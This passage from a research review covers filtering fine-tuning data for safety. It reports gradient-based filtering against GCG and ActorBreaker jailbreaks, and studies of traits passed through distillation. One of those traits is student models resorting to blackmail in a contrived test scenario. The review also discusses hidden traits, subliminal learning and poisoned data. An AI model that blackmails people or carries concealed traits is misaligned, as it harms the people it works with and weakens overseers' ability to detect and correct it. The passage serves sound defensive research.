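Reddy and colleagues then used their simplified version of LoRIF to screen Tulu 3, a popular open data set for fine-tuning. They grouped 43,469 unsafe answers from another data set, SafeRLHF, into clusters, scored each Tulu 3 example by how closely its gradient matched a cluster's average, and removed the 20% with the highest scores. All the gradients came from a small model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned four larger models on the remaining data, which they called SafeTulu.

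SafeTulu was compared with the full data set and with three other ways of removing 20% of the examples. One removed examples at random. Another used an 8-billion-parameter language model as a judge to rate the safety of each example from 0 to 5. The third was the earlier gradient method of He and colleagues, which subtracts an example's similarity to safe answers from its similarity to harmful ones. The table shows how often GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, got a harmful answer. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

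| Model | All data | Random removal | Language-model judge | He and colleagues | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate for every model. It also gave the lowest rate for ActorBreaker, an attack that builds up to a harmful request over a conversation of innocent-looking questions, but there the success rate was only 3 to 7 percentage points lower than with the full data. Scores for knowledge, maths and coding mostly stayed about the same, and the models did not consistently refuse more harmless requests. The reduction is useful, but many of the attacks still succeeded.

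The judge's poor result is partly due to the size of the cut. On Llama 3.2 1B, Reddy and colleagues also tried other amounts:

| Share removed | Judge: GCG success | Gradients: GCG success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

For cuts of 5% and 10%, the two methods differ by less than the measurement uncertainty. At larger cuts, the judge seems to have run out of examples to flag. Examples tied at the cut-off score were removed at random until the cut was complete. The judge's 20% cut removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples from each of seven subsets of maths, code, tables and science, as expected if the judge had flagged only about 5% of the whole data set and the rest of the cut had been random.

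The judge did about as well as gradients when few examples were removed, but removing more helped only when the examples were selected using gradients. A better judge might narrow the gap. The rubric covered whether a text was suitable for a general audience, penalising such things as mild profanity, but not whether training on it would weaken a model's refusals.

The filter's selections are hard to interpret. It removed failed attempts to run Python code, simple requests for a Python function and chats in English at roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times the usual rate for their subsets. It also tended to remove word problems solved step by step in prose and to keep those solved with algebra. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but stress that these patterns are only suggestive. Nobody has yet removed just the failed Python runs and retrained.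 The filter also removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets of safety data, including plain refusals of illegal requests, so the scores do not neatly separate examples that weaken safety from those that teach it. Unsafe requests and refusals may have similar gradients partly because they share a subject.

### Traits that survive filtering

Removing examples can also fail because no particular group of them is necessary for the trait. This happens in distillation, where a student model trains on answers written by a teacher model. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, by Engels and Nanda (June 2026), examines three traits of Gemini models. The models express negative emotion when someone repeatedly tells them they are wrong, express doubt that the year is 2026, and resort to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

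To find the source of these traits, the Google DeepMind researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo 3, an open model. They kept the prompts fixed and varied the source of the answers. The student doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These traits did not persist when it was trained on the dataset's original answers, so they came mainly from the teacher's answers. Negative emotion depended more on the choice of prompts than on the teacher.

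They then looked for the responsible answers. One of the two answers mentioned a date in 734 of the 10,000 cases and involved role-play in 540. Replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts with Olmo's stopped the date confusion, and doing the same for the role-play prompts stopped the blackmail. Deleting those prompts instead had almost no effect on either trait.

Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, found much the same with open models. In one experiment, training a student model from the Nemotron family on 20,000 answers from a Gemma model raised its blackmail rate from about 5% to 26% of trials. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts from the training data left the rate at 26%. Keeping those prompts but replacing their answers with ones from a model that rarely resorts to blackmail cut the rate to 8.7%.

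Filtering with a language model did not solve the problem either. Conmy had a judge remove every answer with the slightest negative emotion, about 1,000 of the 20,000 answers from another Gemma model. The student still had an average negative-emotion score of 0.68 out of 10. Removing every answer flagged in any of several judging passes eliminated nearly twice as many and lowered the score only to 0.63, a change within the variation between runs. For political censorship, a judge found four answers in 20,000 that touched on sensitive Chinese topics. After training without them, the student still denied about 35% of well-documented facts about such topics, compared with 1% before training. Adding 660 questions on these topics with honest answers lowered the rate to around 5%.

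Subliminal learning is probably not the cause, since the theorem behind it requires teacher and student to start from the same parameters, and these pairs did not. The Google DeepMind researchers consider two other explanations plausible. Answers that no judge would flag may still contain very mild versions of the trait. Alternatively, the student may infer from all the answers together what sort of assistant would write them, and adopt that assistant's other traits. Conmy tested a simple version of the second idea by deleting every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but expressed as much negative emotion as before.

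The blackmail behaviour did not transfer to two smaller student models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, though Conmy thinks the Llama model was too weak to handle the scenario.

### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

These results show a limit of attribution by removal. Deleting one example changes nothing if the rest are enough to produce the trait, as with one copy of a paragraph that occurs twenty times in the training data. The Google DeepMind researchers make this point about training data attribution in general, and it applies even to an exact method such as MAGIC.

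An influence function can also estimate the effect of a replacement, however. To first order, replacing an example $z$ with another answer $z'$ to the same prompt removes one example and adds the other, so the loss on a query changes by

$$\frac{1}{n}\, g_q^\top H^{-1} (g_z - g_{z'})$$

As with Sindlinger and colleagues' pairs of sentences, the subtraction removes what the two answers share, including much of the prompt's effect. Averaging the differences over many pairs can then reveal a trait too weak to see in any one of them. Suppose every difference contains the same component of length 0.05 plus random noise of length 1. The noise is twenty times larger than the shared component in a single pair, but averaging 10,000 pairs shrinks the noise to about 0.01 and leaves the shared component at 0.05.

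In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda apply gradients to pairs of this kind. They use data sets in which a clean teacher and an altered teacher with a hidden trait answered the same prompts. Their method, GradDiff, compares the gradients on the two sets of answers and identifies the trait without a description of what to look for. They also tested which documents to replace.

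Rosser and colleagues consider language-model judges adequate when the behaviour is obvious from the documents, but not when the signal is subtle and spread across the data set. Anthropic reported a similar failure for subliminal learning, where neither prompted language models nor putting the examples into a model's context reliably detected the transmitted traits. Scoring examples one at a time is also limited because the same examples can have little effect in one training set and a large effect in another, as *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows.

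Comparing pairs is hard in practice mainly because it requires clean answers, and a developer who suspects a hidden trait usually has only the suspect data. Another model could answer the same prompts, but its answers would also differ in style, length and format, and those differences could easily be larger than the one caused by the trait.
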